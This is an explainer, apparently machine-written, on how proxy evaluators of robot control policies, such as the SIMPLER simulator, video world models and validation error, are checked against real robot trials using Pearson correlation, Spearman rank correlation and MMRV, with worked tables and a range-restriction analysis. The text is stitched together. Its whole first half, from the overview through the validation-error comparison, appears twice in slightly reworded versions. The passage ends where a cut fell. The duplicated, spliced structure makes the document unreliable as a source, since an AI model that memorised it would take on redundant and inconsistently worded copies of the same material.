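# Rank-correlation and validity metrics for proxy evaluation of control policies

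## How proxy evaluators of robot policies are checked against real trials

Proxy evaluation of a control policy means estimating how well a robot or vehicle will perform with no real-world testing, or with much less of it. The estimate may come from a physics simulator, a learned model that generates video, or a statistic computed on recorded data. Any of these can be wrong, so researchers compare the proxy's scores with real results for a handful of policies. Robotics papers mostly measure the match with the Pearson correlation, the Spearman rank correlation and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). A proxy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

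A policy is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns observations and instructions into actions. For a robot arm, the observation is typically a camera image, the instruction is a short sentence such as "pick coke can", and the action is a small movement of the gripper. Each attempt at a task, called a rollout, is scored as a success or failure by a criterion the tester sets in advance, such as whether the drawer has opened by at least 1.5 cm. If a policy succeeds in *k* of *n* rollouts, its success rate is *k*/*n*. Testers shift the objects or the robot between rollouts, so the success rate estimates the chance of success over that range of starting positions and is weak evidence about performance outside it.

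### Why real trials are in short supply

A rollout on a physical robot may last only a few minutes, but someone has to supervise the arm, put the objects back and record the result. A few dozen rollouts are enough for a policy that does one task, but a generalist policy, which follows instructions in ordinary language and attempts many tasks, needs hundreds. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing the open-source policy OpenVLA with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot setups at three institutions, and over 100 hours of human labour. Testing during development probably multiplied that several times.

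Real trials can themselves be automated. Zhou and colleagues trained one model to judge success from the camera image and another to reset the scene, which cut human time by more than 99%. The arm still had to perform every rollout physically, and after about eight hours of continuous work its motors overheated and the scores began to drift.

Some trials are also dangerous. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that operators stopped testing one barely trained policy on drawers after two rollouts because they thought it would damage the robot. Safety tests are worse, since they try to provoke bad behaviour. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes tests of whether a policy would close a laptop with scissors lying on it, or reach for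 a block beside a person's hand. The researchers ran such scenes in generated video before staging them with real props, and the policy did both in each setting.

### Simulators, world models and validation error

A physics simulator computes how bodies move and collide, and renders an image of the result. The policy receives that image and returns an action, which the simulator uses to compute the next moment. This is fast and needs little hardware. Li and colleagues ran their simulator at about seven times real speed on a single consumer graphics card. Contact and friction are hard to model accurately, and cloth and liquids are harder still. A policy trained on real camera images may also behave differently when the lighting or textures look artificial.

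A learned world model predicts what the robot's cameras will see, instead of computing it from hand-built physics. Choromanski and colleagues further trained Veo 2, Google's video generator, on robot recordings so that it could generate the next camera images from the current ones and a sequence of planned robot poses. The policy acts on the generated images much as it would on real ones, and people watch the resulting eight-second clips and mark each as a success or a failure. An image editor can add an object such as a pair of scissors to a photograph of the table, so nobody has to model it. However, the generated video may be wrong. In one clip, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling a different one.

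The proxy that requires the least work is validation error, which involves no rollouts. Most of these policies learn by imitating demonstrations that people record while steering the robot by hand. A researcher sets aside some demonstrations, feeds the policy each recorded image, and averages the squared difference between the action it proposes and the action the person took. This is the standard way to choose between models for many other kinds of neural network, but here it leaves out the effects of the policy's own mistakes. In a rollout, a small mistake changes what the camera sees next, and the policy has to cope with the consequences, whereas the next image in the validation calculation is always the one the human operator reached.

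### Paired evaluation

None of these proxies earns trust by looking realistic. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) makes the point for simulators: their usefulness has to come from paired measurements, and visual realism alone does not establish it. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a policy built on a network that already handles images and text.) The procedure is short:

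1. Choose a policy set, meaning the group of policies to compare, and the tasks on which to compare them.
2. Run every policy on the real robot and record its success rate. For *N* policies this gives a list *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ, with *n* = *N*.
3. Run the same policies in the proxy, on matching tasks and starting conditions, to get a second list *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ. For validation error, the second list holds the negative of the error, so that higher still means better.
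4. Compute an agreement score from the two lists.

How closely the test conditions match those of the real trials depends on the proxy. With a world model, the match can be very close. Choromanski and colleagues used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and started each generated rollout from the robot's own camera images of the real scene. With a simulator, someone has to rebuild the scene, so the match is limited by how accurately they rebuild it.

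The agreement score is calculated from far fewer data points than there are rollouts. Eight policies tested on 80 combinations make 640 real rollouts, but averaging leaves only eight pairs of numbers to correlate. Studies also differ in what they count as a data point. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, calculates its correlations over 16 pooled method-task pairs. The 2024 study whose approach later work in this field followed calculates most of its scores over the policies within one task.

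### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues created SIMPLER (Simulated Manipulation Policy Evaluation for Real Robot Setups), a set of simulated environments used only to test policies trained on real data. Robotics researchers had long done the reverse, training policies in simulation in the hope that they would work on real robots.

Li and colleagues wanted their simulator to preserve the relative performance of policies, so that a policy that beats another on the real robot also beats it in simulation. They wrote that a simulator "will always be an imperfect proxy for the real world", and they did not try to reproduce a policy's real behaviour one to one. Relative performance is most of what a developer needs to choose between two training recipes. This aim also meant they did not have to build an exact digital copy of each laboratory, and they concentrated on two differences between simulation and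 reality, the robot's controller and the look of the scene.

The controller's stiffness and damping settings affect how the arm moves in response to a command. When the team copied these settings from the real controller, the simulated arm missed the can. So they replayed recorded action sequences in the simulator, measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the recorded path in position and rotation, and searched for the settings that minimised this error. On the can-picking task, the tuned controller had a tracking error of 0.131 and an MMRV of 0.031 (lower is better for both). Deliberately worse settings, with tracking errors of 0.267 and 0.432, raised MMRV to 0.070 and 0.100.

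In what they call Visual Matching, they pasted a photograph of the real room behind the simulated robot and objects, projected real textures onto the objects, and recoloured the arm to match video of the real one. Matching only part of the scene could be worse than matching none of it. In a drawer test with three policies, MMRV was 0.087 with no matching, 0.142 with the background and drawer matched but not the robot, and 0.050 with everything matched. The team suspects that inconsistency between the parts of a scene disrupts the policies. They also tried Variant Aggregation, which averages results over varied backgrounds, lighting, table textures and clutter, but it did worse overall.

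The simulation used rough values for mass and friction, often with a single density for a whole object. This was tolerable because the policies kept their order when these values changed. Varying them over a plausible range moved success rates by up to 15%, but on the can task MMRV stayed at 0.031 for every combination of can mass and gripper friction tested.

The study covers the Google Robot (a mobile machine with a camera in its head) and the WidowX (a small tabletop arm). In the published version, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2025) report over 1,500 paired evaluations across eight families of tasks. Real and simulated trials are matched by starting condition, but not one to one. For the Google Robot, each real starting position is simulated with each of four arm colours, and the randomised Octo policy is also run with three random seeds.

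### The six Google Robot policies

The study's per-policy data is its most useful part for understanding the metrics. Three of the six policies are checkpoints from one training run of RT-1, a Google policy, taken at the beginning, 15% of the way through, and at the end, when training had converged. RT-1-X and Octo-Base were trained on a larger dataset pooled from many robots, and RT-2-X builds on a vision-language model. The three tasks are picking up an empty Coke can (75 real rollouts per policy), moving one named object near another (60), and opening or closing a cabinet drawer (54). The simulated columns are the Visual Matching results.

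| Policy | Coke Can, real | Coke Can, sim | Move Near, real | Move Near, sim | Drawer, real | Drawer, sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Converged) | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.633 | 0.442 | 0.870 | 0.730 |
| RT-1 (15%) | 0.920 | 0.710 | 0.583 | 0.354 | 0.796 | 0.565 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.567 | 0.450 | 0.317 | 0.630 | 0.597 |
| RT-2-X | 0.907 | 0.787 | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.481 | 0.250 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.350 | 0.042 | 0.333 | 0.227 |
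| RT-1 (Begin) | 0.133 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.000* | 0.139 |

The asterisk marks the policy whose drawer trials the operators stopped after two rollouts, so its recorded rate of zero is partly a judgement. The ranking is the same as long as the true rate is below Octo-Base's 0.333, which seems likely for a network that had barely started training, but the exact value affects the Pearson correlation.

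The simulator broadly separates the strong policies from the weak ones, but its rates often differ a good deal from the real ones. In 14 of the 18 pairs, the simulated rate is lower than the real one, sometimes by 20 or 30 percentage points.

### Which scores SIMPLER used

Li and colleagues reported two agreement scores. One was Pearson *r*, taken from earlier work on robot navigation, which measures how closely paired simulated and real results follow a straight line. They argued against relying on it alone because it penalises a simulator that ranks policies correctly when the relationship between simulated and real results is curved, and because small random differences can change it greatly when all the policies perform about equally well in reality.

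Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of policies, so it doesn't penalise a proxy for a curved relationship between simulated and real success rates. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* argues that this is not enough, because Spearman's treats all swaps of neighbouring ranks alike. Swapping two policies whose real success rates differ by one percentage point may be noise, while swapping two that differ by 40 points means the simulator has failed. The paper therefore proposes mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which finds, for each policy, the largest real performance gap to any policy that the simulator wrongly ordered against it, and averages those gaps. The paper's code, *SimplerEnv*, includes functions for MMRV and Pearson *r*, along with the real and simulated success rates, so that others can score their own proxies against the same robots.

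Later papers use Spearman correlation again, despite the 2024 objection to what it leaves out. *H2RBench* reports it alongside the other two metrics, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* treats rank-based scores as the better guide to whether a simulator would select the right model, with MMRV adding a penalty for the size of the mistake. This seems reasonable, since what Spearman leaves out matters less when MMRV is also reported.

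### SIMPLER against validation error

To show that simulation was worth the trouble, Li and colleagues scored validation error in the same way on the same six policies. Here are the results for the Google Robot, including a longer task in which the robot opens the top drawer and puts an apple in it:

| Task | MMRV, SIMPLER | MMRV, validation error | *r*, SIMPLER | *r*, validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
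| Pick Coke Can | 0.031 | 0.412 | 0.976 | 0.464 |
| Move Near | 0.111 | 0.408 | 0.855 | 0.230 |
| Open or close drawer | 0.055 | 0.346 | 0.915 | 0.264 |
| Open drawer, place apple | 0.000 | 0.265 | 0.969 | 0.198 |

The usually cited averages for SIMPLER are an MMRV of 0.056 and a Pearson *r* of 0.924, compared with 0.375 and 0.308 for validation error. They are taken over three tasks, with the two drawer tasks merged into a single "Drawer" entry (MMRV 0.027, *r* 0.942). Using the plain open-or-close task alone for that entry changes SIMPLER's averages only slightly, to 0.066 and 0.915. MMRV is in units of real success rate, so on average, a policy's worst misordering under validation error was against another whose real success rate differed by 37 or 38 percentage points, compared with about six under SIMPLER.

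The validation-error baseline was at a disadvantage because the team computed it on only 25 demonstrations. For the Google Robot, they drew these from the training data because no held-out set was public, and error on training data is a poor guide to how well a policy will perform. They did have held-out demonstrations for the WidowX, but the correlation was negative on all four tasks, meaning that policies with lower error tended to do worse on the robot. That comparison included only three policies, so I would not rely on the exact values.

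## How proxy evaluators of robot policies are checked against real trials

Proxy evaluation of a control policy means estimating how well a robot or vehicle will perform with far fewer real-world runs, or none. The estimate may come from a physics simulator, a learned model that generates video, or a statistic computed on recorded data. Any of these can be wrong, so researchers compare the proxy's scores with real results for a handful of policies and measure the agreement. Robotics papers mostly use three metrics for this: the Pearson correlation, the Spearman rank correlation and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Because these measure different things, a proxy can do well on one and badly on another.

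A policy is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns observations and instructions into actions. For a robot arm, the observation is typically a camera image, the instruction is a short sentence such as "pick coke can", and the action is a small movement of the gripper. A rollout is one attempt at a task. It counts as a success or failure by a criterion the tester fixes in advance, such as the drawer opening by at least 1.5 cm. A policy that succeeds in *k* of *n* rollouts has a success rate of *k*/*n*. Testers shift the objects or the robot between rollouts, so the success rate estimates the chance of success over that range of starting positions.

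### Why real trials are in short supply

A rollout on a physical robot may last only a few minutes, but someone has to supervise the arm, reset the objects and record the result. A few dozen rollouts are enough for a policy that does one task, but a generalist policy, which follows ordinary-language instructions and attempts many tasks, may need hundreds. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing the open-source policy OpenVLA with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot setups at three institutions, and over 100 hours of human labour. Testing during development probably brought the total to several times that.

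Zhou and colleagues automated real trials by training one model to judge success from the camera image and another to reset the scene. This cut human time by more than 99%, but the arm still had to perform every rollout physically. After about eight hours of continuous work, its motors overheated and the scores began to drift.

Some trials are also dangerous. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that operators stopped testing one barely trained policy on drawers after two rollouts because they thought it could damage the robot. Safety tests are more dangerous still, since they are meant to provoke bad behaviour. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether a policy would close a laptop with scissors lying on it, or touch a person's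 hand while grabbing a block. They ran such scenes in generated video before staging them with real props, and the policy did both things in the video and again with the props.

### Simulators, world models and validation error

A physics simulator computes how bodies move and collide, and renders an image of the result. The policy receives that image and returns an action, which the simulator uses to compute the next moment. Simulation is fast and inexpensive. Li and colleagues ran theirs at about seven times real speed on a consumer graphics card. However, contact and friction are hard to model accurately, and cloth and liquids are harder still. Appearance is also a weakness, since a policy trained on real camera images may behave differently when the lighting or textures look artificial.

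A learned world model predicts camera images instead of simulating the scene with hand-built physics. Choromanski and colleagues took Veo 2, Google's video generator, and trained it further on robot recordings until it could generate the next camera images from the current ones and a sequence of planned robot poses. The policy then acts on the generated images much as it would on real ones, and people watch the resulting eight-second clips and mark each as a success or a failure. An image editor can add an object such as a pair of scissors to a photograph of the table, so nobody has to build a physical model of it. However, the generated video may be wrong. In one clip, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling a different one.

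The proxy that takes the least work requires no rollouts. Most of these policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which people record while steering the robot. A researcher can set some demonstrations aside, feed the policy each recorded image, and average the squared difference between the action it proposes and the action the person took. Researchers elsewhere in machine learning commonly use this average, called the validation error, to choose between models. For robot policies, it doesn't measure how well the policy copes with the consequences of its own mistakes, because a small mistake in a rollout changes the next camera image, while the next image in the validation calculation always comes from the human's demonstration.

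### Paired evaluation

A realistic picture is no proof that a proxy works. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) makes the point for simulators: the evidence has to come from paired measurements, in simulation and in reality. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a policy built on a network that already handles images and text.) The procedure is short:

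1. Choose a policy set, meaning the group of policies to compare, and the tasks on which to compare them.
2. Run every policy on the real robot and record its success rate. For $N$ policies this gives a list $R_1, \dots, R_N$.
3. Run the same policies in the proxy, on matching tasks and starting conditions, to get a second list $S_1, \dots, S_N$. For validation error, the second list holds the negative of the error, so that higher still means better.
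4. Compute an agreement score from the two lists.

How closely the test conditions match those of the real trials depends on the proxy. With a world model, the match can be very close. Choromanski and colleagues used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and started each generated rollout from the robot's own camera images of the scene. With a simulator, someone has to rebuild the scene, so the accuracy of the reconstruction limits the match.

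The agreement score is computed from far fewer data points than there are rollouts. Eight policies with one rollout on each of 80 combinations make 640 real rollouts, but averaging leaves only eight pairs of numbers to correlate. Studies also differ in what they count as a data point. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well robots learn from human demonstrations, computes its correlations over 16 pooled method-task pairs. The 2024 study that set the pattern for this field mostly computes them over the policies within one task.

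### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues developed SIMPLER (Simulated Manipulation Policy Evaluation for Real Robot Setups), a set of simulated environments for testing policies trained on real data. Robotics researchers had long used simulation to train policies, hoping they would work on real robots, but SIMPLER uses it only for evaluation.

Li and colleagues wanted a policy that beats another on the real robot to beat it in the simulator too. They wrote that a simulator "will always be an imperfect proxy for the real world", and they did not try to reproduce a policy's real behaviour one to one. Relative performance is nearly all a developer needs to choose between two training recipes. This aim also did not require an exact digital copy of each laboratory, and they focused on the robot's controller and the look of the scene.

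The controller's stiffness and damping settings determine how the arm moves in response to a command. When the simulator used the real controller's values, the simulated arm missed the can. So the team replayed recorded action sequences in the simulator, measured how far the gripper strayed from the recorded path in position and rotation, and searched for the settings that minimized this error. On the can-picking task, the tuned controller had a tracking error of 0.131 and an MMRV of 0.031 (lower is better for both). With two worse settings, whose tracking errors were 0.267 and 0.432, MMRV rose to 0.070 and 0.100.

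Visual Matching pastes a photograph of the real room behind the simulated robot and objects, projects real textures onto the objects, and recolours the arm to match video of the real one. In a drawer test with three policies, partial matching was worse than no matching. MMRV was 0.087 with no matching, 0.142 with the background and drawer matched but not the robot, and 0.050 with everything matched. The team suspects that inconsistency between the parts of a scene throws the policies off. They also tried the opposite approach, Variant Aggregation, which varies backgrounds, lighting, table textures and clutter and averages the results. It did worse, with an average MMRV of 0.143 against 0.056 for Visual Matching.

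The simulations used rough values for mass and friction, often with one density for a whole object, and this proved tolerable. Varying such properties over a plausible range changed success rates by up to 15%, but on the can task the policies kept the same order and MMRV stayed at 0.031 for every combination of can mass and gripper friction tested.

The study covers two robots: the Google Robot, which has a camera in its head, and the WidowX, a small tabletop arm. In the published version, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2025) report over 1,500 paired evaluations across eight families of tasks. They pair real and simulated trials by starting condition, and run more trials in simulation than on the robot. For the Google Robot, they simulate each real starting position with four different arm colours, and for Octo, a stochastic policy, they also use three random seeds.

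### The six Google Robot policies

The study's per-policy data is its most useful part for understanding the metrics. Three of the six policies are checkpoints from one training run of RT-1, a Google policy, listed in the released code, *SimplerEnv*, at 1,120 training steps (Begin), 58,240 (15%) and 400,120 (Converged). RT-1-X and Octo-Base learned from data pooled across many robots, and RT-2-X builds on a vision-language model. The three tasks are picking up an empty Coke can (75 real rollouts per policy), moving one named object near another (60), and opening or closing a cabinet drawer (54). The simulated columns are the Visual Matching results.

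| Policy | Coke Can, real | Coke Can, sim | Move Near, real | Move Near, sim | Drawer, real | Drawer, sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Converged) | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.633 | 0.442 | 0.870 | 0.730 |
| RT-1 (15%) | 0.920 | 0.710 | 0.583 | 0.354 | 0.796 | 0.565 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.567 | 0.450 | 0.317 | 0.630 | 0.597 |
| RT-2-X | 0.907 | 0.787 | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.481 | 0.250 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.350 | 0.042 | 0.333 | 0.227 |
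| RT-1 (Begin) | 0.133 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.000* | 0.139 |

The asterisk marks the policy whose drawer trials the operators stopped after two rollouts, so its rate of zero is partly a judgement call. The zero affects the Pearson correlation, but it doesn't change the ranking if the true rate is below Octo-Base's 0.333, which seems likely because the network had barely started training.

Policies that do better in real trials generally do better in the simulator too, but their success rates often differ substantially between the two. In 14 of the 18 pairs, the simulated rate is lower than the real one, sometimes by 20 or 30 percentage points.

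Li and colleagues also tested whether the simulator could predict how a visual change would affect the policies on the real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and RT-1-X less so. When the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper and reran the can task, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 0.293 to zero and RT-1-X's from 0.760 to 0.520. Li and colleagues count this as a success for the simulator. It is one in proportional terms, since Octo-Base lost its entire success rate and RT-1-X about a third, but the two drops are close in percentage points (29 and 24).

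### Which scores SIMPLER used

Li and colleagues reported two agreement scores. One was Pearson *r*, taken from earlier work on robot navigation, which measures how closely the pairs of simulated and real results follow a straight line. They gave two reasons not to rely on it alone. It penalises a simulator that ranks the policies correctly if the relationship is curved, and small random differences can change it greatly when all the policies perform about equally well in reality.

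Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the policies, so unlike Pearson's *r*, it does not penalize a proxy whose scores rise with real performance along a curve. *SimplerEnv* proposes mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) instead, because Spearman's correlation ignores how far apart the policies really are. Swapping two policies whose real success rates differ by one percentage point may be noise, but swapping two that differ by 40 points means the simulator has failed. For each policy, MMRV finds the largest real performance gap to any policy that the simulator wrongly ordered against it, then averages those gaps over all policies. *SimplerEnv* includes functions for MMRV and Pearson's *r*, along with the real and simulated success rates, so that others can score their own proxies against the same real results.

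Later papers added Spearman despite the 2024 objection to what it leaves out. *H2RBench* reports it beside the other two metrics. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* treats rank-based scores as the better guide to whether a simulator would select the right model, with MMRV adding a penalty for the size of the mistake. Adding Spearman seems reasonable, since what it leaves out matters less when MMRV is also reported.

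### SIMPLER against validation error

To show that simulation was worth the trouble, Li and colleagues scored validation error in the same way on the same six policies. The results for the Google Robot include a longer task, in which the robot opens the top drawer and puts an apple in it:

| Task | MMRV, SIMPLER | MMRV, validation error | *r*, SIMPLER | *r*, validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
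| Pick Coke Can | 0.031 | 0.412 | 0.976 | 0.464 |
| Move Near | 0.111 | 0.408 | 0.855 | 0.230 |
| Open or close drawer | 0.055 | 0.346 | 0.915 | 0.264 |
| Open drawer, place apple | 0.000 | 0.265 | 0.969 | 0.198 |

SIMPLER averages an MMRV of 0.056 and a Pearson *r* of 0.924, compared with 0.375 and 0.308 for validation error. These averages cover three tasks, with the two drawer tasks merged into a single "Drawer" entry, for which SIMPLER has an MMRV of 0.027 and an *r* of 0.942. Using only the plain open-or-close task for that entry gives SIMPLER averages of 0.066 and 0.915, which does not materially change the comparison. MMRV is in units of real success rate, so a policy's worst misordering spanned an average of 37.5 percentage points of real performance under validation error and about six under SIMPLER.

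The SIMPLER team computed the baseline, validation error, on only 25 demonstrations, which put it at a disadvantage. For the Google Robot, they drew these from the training data because no held-out set was public, and a network's error on its training data is a poor guide to how it will do on other data. For the WidowX, they had held-out demonstrations, but the correlation between validation performance and real success was negative on all four tasks, meaning that policies with lower error tended to do worse on the robot. SIMPLER ordered the policies correctly on three of those tasks. The exact correlation values mean little with only three policies, but Zhou and colleagues later tested six policies with 50 rollouts each per task and also found a negative correlation.

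SIMPLER's main scores come from policies released by the end of 2023. Zhou and colleagues found it a better proxy than validation error, but unreliable on their set of mostly newer policies. Jain, Zhang and colleagues report that simulated and real performance still correlate poorly for current generalist policies.

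## Pearson correlation and linear agreement

Plot each policy as a point, with its real success rate on one axis and its proxy score on the other. Pearson *r* measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For $N$ policies with real rates $R_i$ and proxy scores $S_i$, whose averages are $\bar R$ and $\bar S$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-\bar S)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

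A policy adds to the numerator if it is above average on both scales or below average on both, and subtracts from it otherwise. Dividing by the two spreads keeps *r* between -1 and 1. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, -1 means a falling line, and 0 means no linear trend.

SIMPLER's Pick Coke Can results make a convenient example. The six policies average 0.644 on the real robot and 0.520 in the simulator, and their distances from those averages are as follows:

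| Policy | Real minus average | Sim minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Converged) | +0.209 | +0.337 | 0.0704 |
| RT-1 (15%) | +0.276 | +0.190 | 0.0525 |
| RT-1-X | +0.116 | +0.047 | 0.0055 |
| RT-2-X | +0.263 | +0.267 | 0.0702 |
| Octo-Base | -0.351 | -0.350 | 0.1228 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | -0.511 | -0.493 | 0.2519 |

The products sum to 0.5733. The squared distances sum to 0.5868 for the real rates and 0.5887 for the simulated ones, so the denominator is 0.5878 and *r* is 0.975. Li and colleagues report 0.976, presumably from unrounded rates. The two weakest policies account for almost two-thirds of the numerator.

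### Shifted and rescaled scores

Replacing every proxy score $S_i$ with $a + bS_i$, where $b$ is positive, does not change *r*. The average becomes $a + b\bar S$, so each policy's distance from the average becomes $b(S_i - \bar S)$. The constant $a$ drops out, and $b$ cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. If SIMPLER's Coke Can success rates were all halved, the best policy would succeed in 43% of simulated attempts instead of 86%, and *r* would still be 0.975.

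Pearson's *r* can be high even when success rates in simulation differ from those on the real robot. *DREAM* (2026) compares three policies on a real robot and in a simulated reconstruction of its workspace, and reports an *r* of 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on the other. Simulated success was still 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in every case but one.

In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people had an *r* of 0.94, yet one meter could plausibly read anywhere from 80 litres per minute below the other to 76 above it, a range far too wide for clinical use. They concluded that *r* does not indicate agreement, because points on any straight line give a perfect correlation, but only points on the line of equality agree.

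The complaint is weaker when the proxy is used to compare policies. A simulator that lowers every policy's success rate by ten percentage points leaves the differences between policies unchanged, but the error is a serious problem for anyone who needs the success rate itself.

### The navigation study behind the metric

Robotics researchers began using *r* to test simulators in work on navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues asked whether a method that beats another in simulation would also beat it on a robot. They used the Habitat simulator, which had been used for a public navigation contest that year. The robot had to drive to a point given by its distance and direction, and a run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of that point.

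The team arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre room and scanned each layout in 3D. They then ran nine navigation models, all trained in simulation, on a small wheeled robot in the room and on a simulated robot in the scans. Each model drove each of five routes per layout three times, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours.

The Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC) is the Pearson correlation between simulation and real-world scores. It was computed for the success rate and for SPL, a score that gives a successful run less credit the longer its route is relative to the shortest one.

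| | Contest settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| *r* for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| *r* for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Under the contest settings, all but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. Much of this mismatch came from how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped when it touched something. The models had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts.

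The researchers tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the one with the highest *r*. That combination had no sliding and no movement error. Because they chose the settings using the same nine models and room as the reported result, the tuned figures are probably somewhat inflated. Turning off sliding is easy to justify physically, but the absence of movement error is more surprising because real robots move imprecisely. The researchers took it as a sign that their model of the error was wrong.

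The per-model SPL scores also show that *r* is only loosely related to particular decisions, such as which model to choose. The best model on the real robot, with an SPL of 0.74, also ranked first in simulation under both settings, so a developer who picked the top model in simulation would have chosen correctly even when *r* was 0.603. However, its lead over the runner-up in simulation was only 0.01 with the contest settings and 0.06 after tuning.

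Later studies also used SRCC. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an SRCC of -0.475 between real robot performance and CortexBench, a general simulation benchmark, and 0.895 when the simulation matched the real experiments. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, still lists SRCC among the ways to measure a simulator's fidelity. World-model papers now report it as a main result too. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports an *r* of 0.989 over eight policies between its generated rollouts and RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-world trials.

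### Dependence on the spread of policies

How impressive a high *r* is depends on which policies are included. Removing Octo-Base and RT-1 (Begin) from the Coke Can results lowers *r* from 0.975 to 0.62, although the simulator and the other four policies' scores are unchanged. Removing RT-1-X as well lowers it to about -0.93. The remaining three policies succeeded in 64, 68 and 69 of their 75 real attempts, and the simulator happens to rank them in the reverse order.

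The general effect is known as range restriction. Suppose proxy scores follow a line of slope $b$ with some random scatter around it. If $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the policies' real success rates and $\sigma_e$ is that of the scatter, then

$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_R}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

A proxy with a slope of 1 and a scatter of 10 percentage points has an *r* of 0.95 when the policies' real rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, but only 0.45 when the standard deviation is 5 points. Bland and Altman (2003) demonstrated this effect of range in *Applying the Right Statistics*, using artificial data in which two measurements were equally good across the whole range. The correlation was 0.86 over all 100 cases, but 0.60 in the lower part of the range and 0.62 in the upper part.

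Psychologists have a correction for this, because employers and universities can check an entrance test only on the people they admitted. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard version, due to Thorndike:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

$r$ is the correlation in the narrow group, and $u$ is the standard deviation in the full group divided by that in the narrow one. For the Coke Can policies, the real rates have a standard deviation of 34 points over all six and 7 points over the best four, so $u$ is about 4.7. Substituting $r = 0.62$ gives 0.97, almost exactly the six-policy value. The drop is therefore about what the narrower range would produce by itself, and is not evidence that SIMPLER is worse at scoring strong policies. The formula assumes a straight line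 with even scatter, and four points are too few to test that well.

The 0.975 figure is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the simulator can distinguish a working policy from a hopeless one. Most developers are choosing between policies that all work fairly well, so 0.62 is more relevant to them.

A wide policy set also makes *r* hard to move. It stayed between 0.957 and 0.990 when Li and colleagues varied the can's mass and the gripper's friction. In a narrow set *r* is easy to move, which was one of their two objections to it. Had RT-1 (Converged) succeeded five more times in its 75 real attempts, *r* over the best four policies would have risen from 0.62 to 0.87. Over all six it would have gone from 0.975 to 0.988. (How much of any given *r* is luck is a matter for confidence intervals.)

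Researchers can therefore easily get a high *r*, intentionally or not, by including a policy that barely works. Such a policy is worth including, since a proxy that couldn't identify it would be useless. But its effect on *r* means that values from different policy sets are not comparable.

*BWM* (2026), for example, reports a benchmark that runs five versions of one policy, with different capability levels, in six world models. Ctrl-World has the highest *r*, at 0.986, and the lowest is 0.483. *PolaRiS* (2025) compared Ctrl-World with real robots in varied scenes and found that it often hallucinated when the robot touched objects and clearly misranked policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. The spread in policy capability may explain only part of this contrast, because the first test also used another simulator as its reference. The 0.986 was measured on one set of policies and scenes and shouldn't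 be assumed to hold for others.

Range restriction, where the policies perform too similarly, can also be wrongly blamed for a low *r*. SIMPLER averaged an *r* of 0.924 on the Google Robot, but *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* found an average of only 0.402 with five newer policies, under changes to the scene's appearance, the layout and the wording of instructions. For reworded instructions, *r* was 0.086 and MMRV was 0.226. A rank violation can't exceed the real gap between two policies, so at least two of the five must have differed by 22.6 points or more in reality, which is a wide enough gap for a decent simulator to detect.

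### Cases where *r* has to be 1

With two policies, *r* tells you nothing beyond whether the proxy put them in the right order. A straight line passes through any two points, so *r* is 1 if the order is right and -1 if it is wrong. (If the policies tie on either scale, the denominator is zero and *r* is undefined.)

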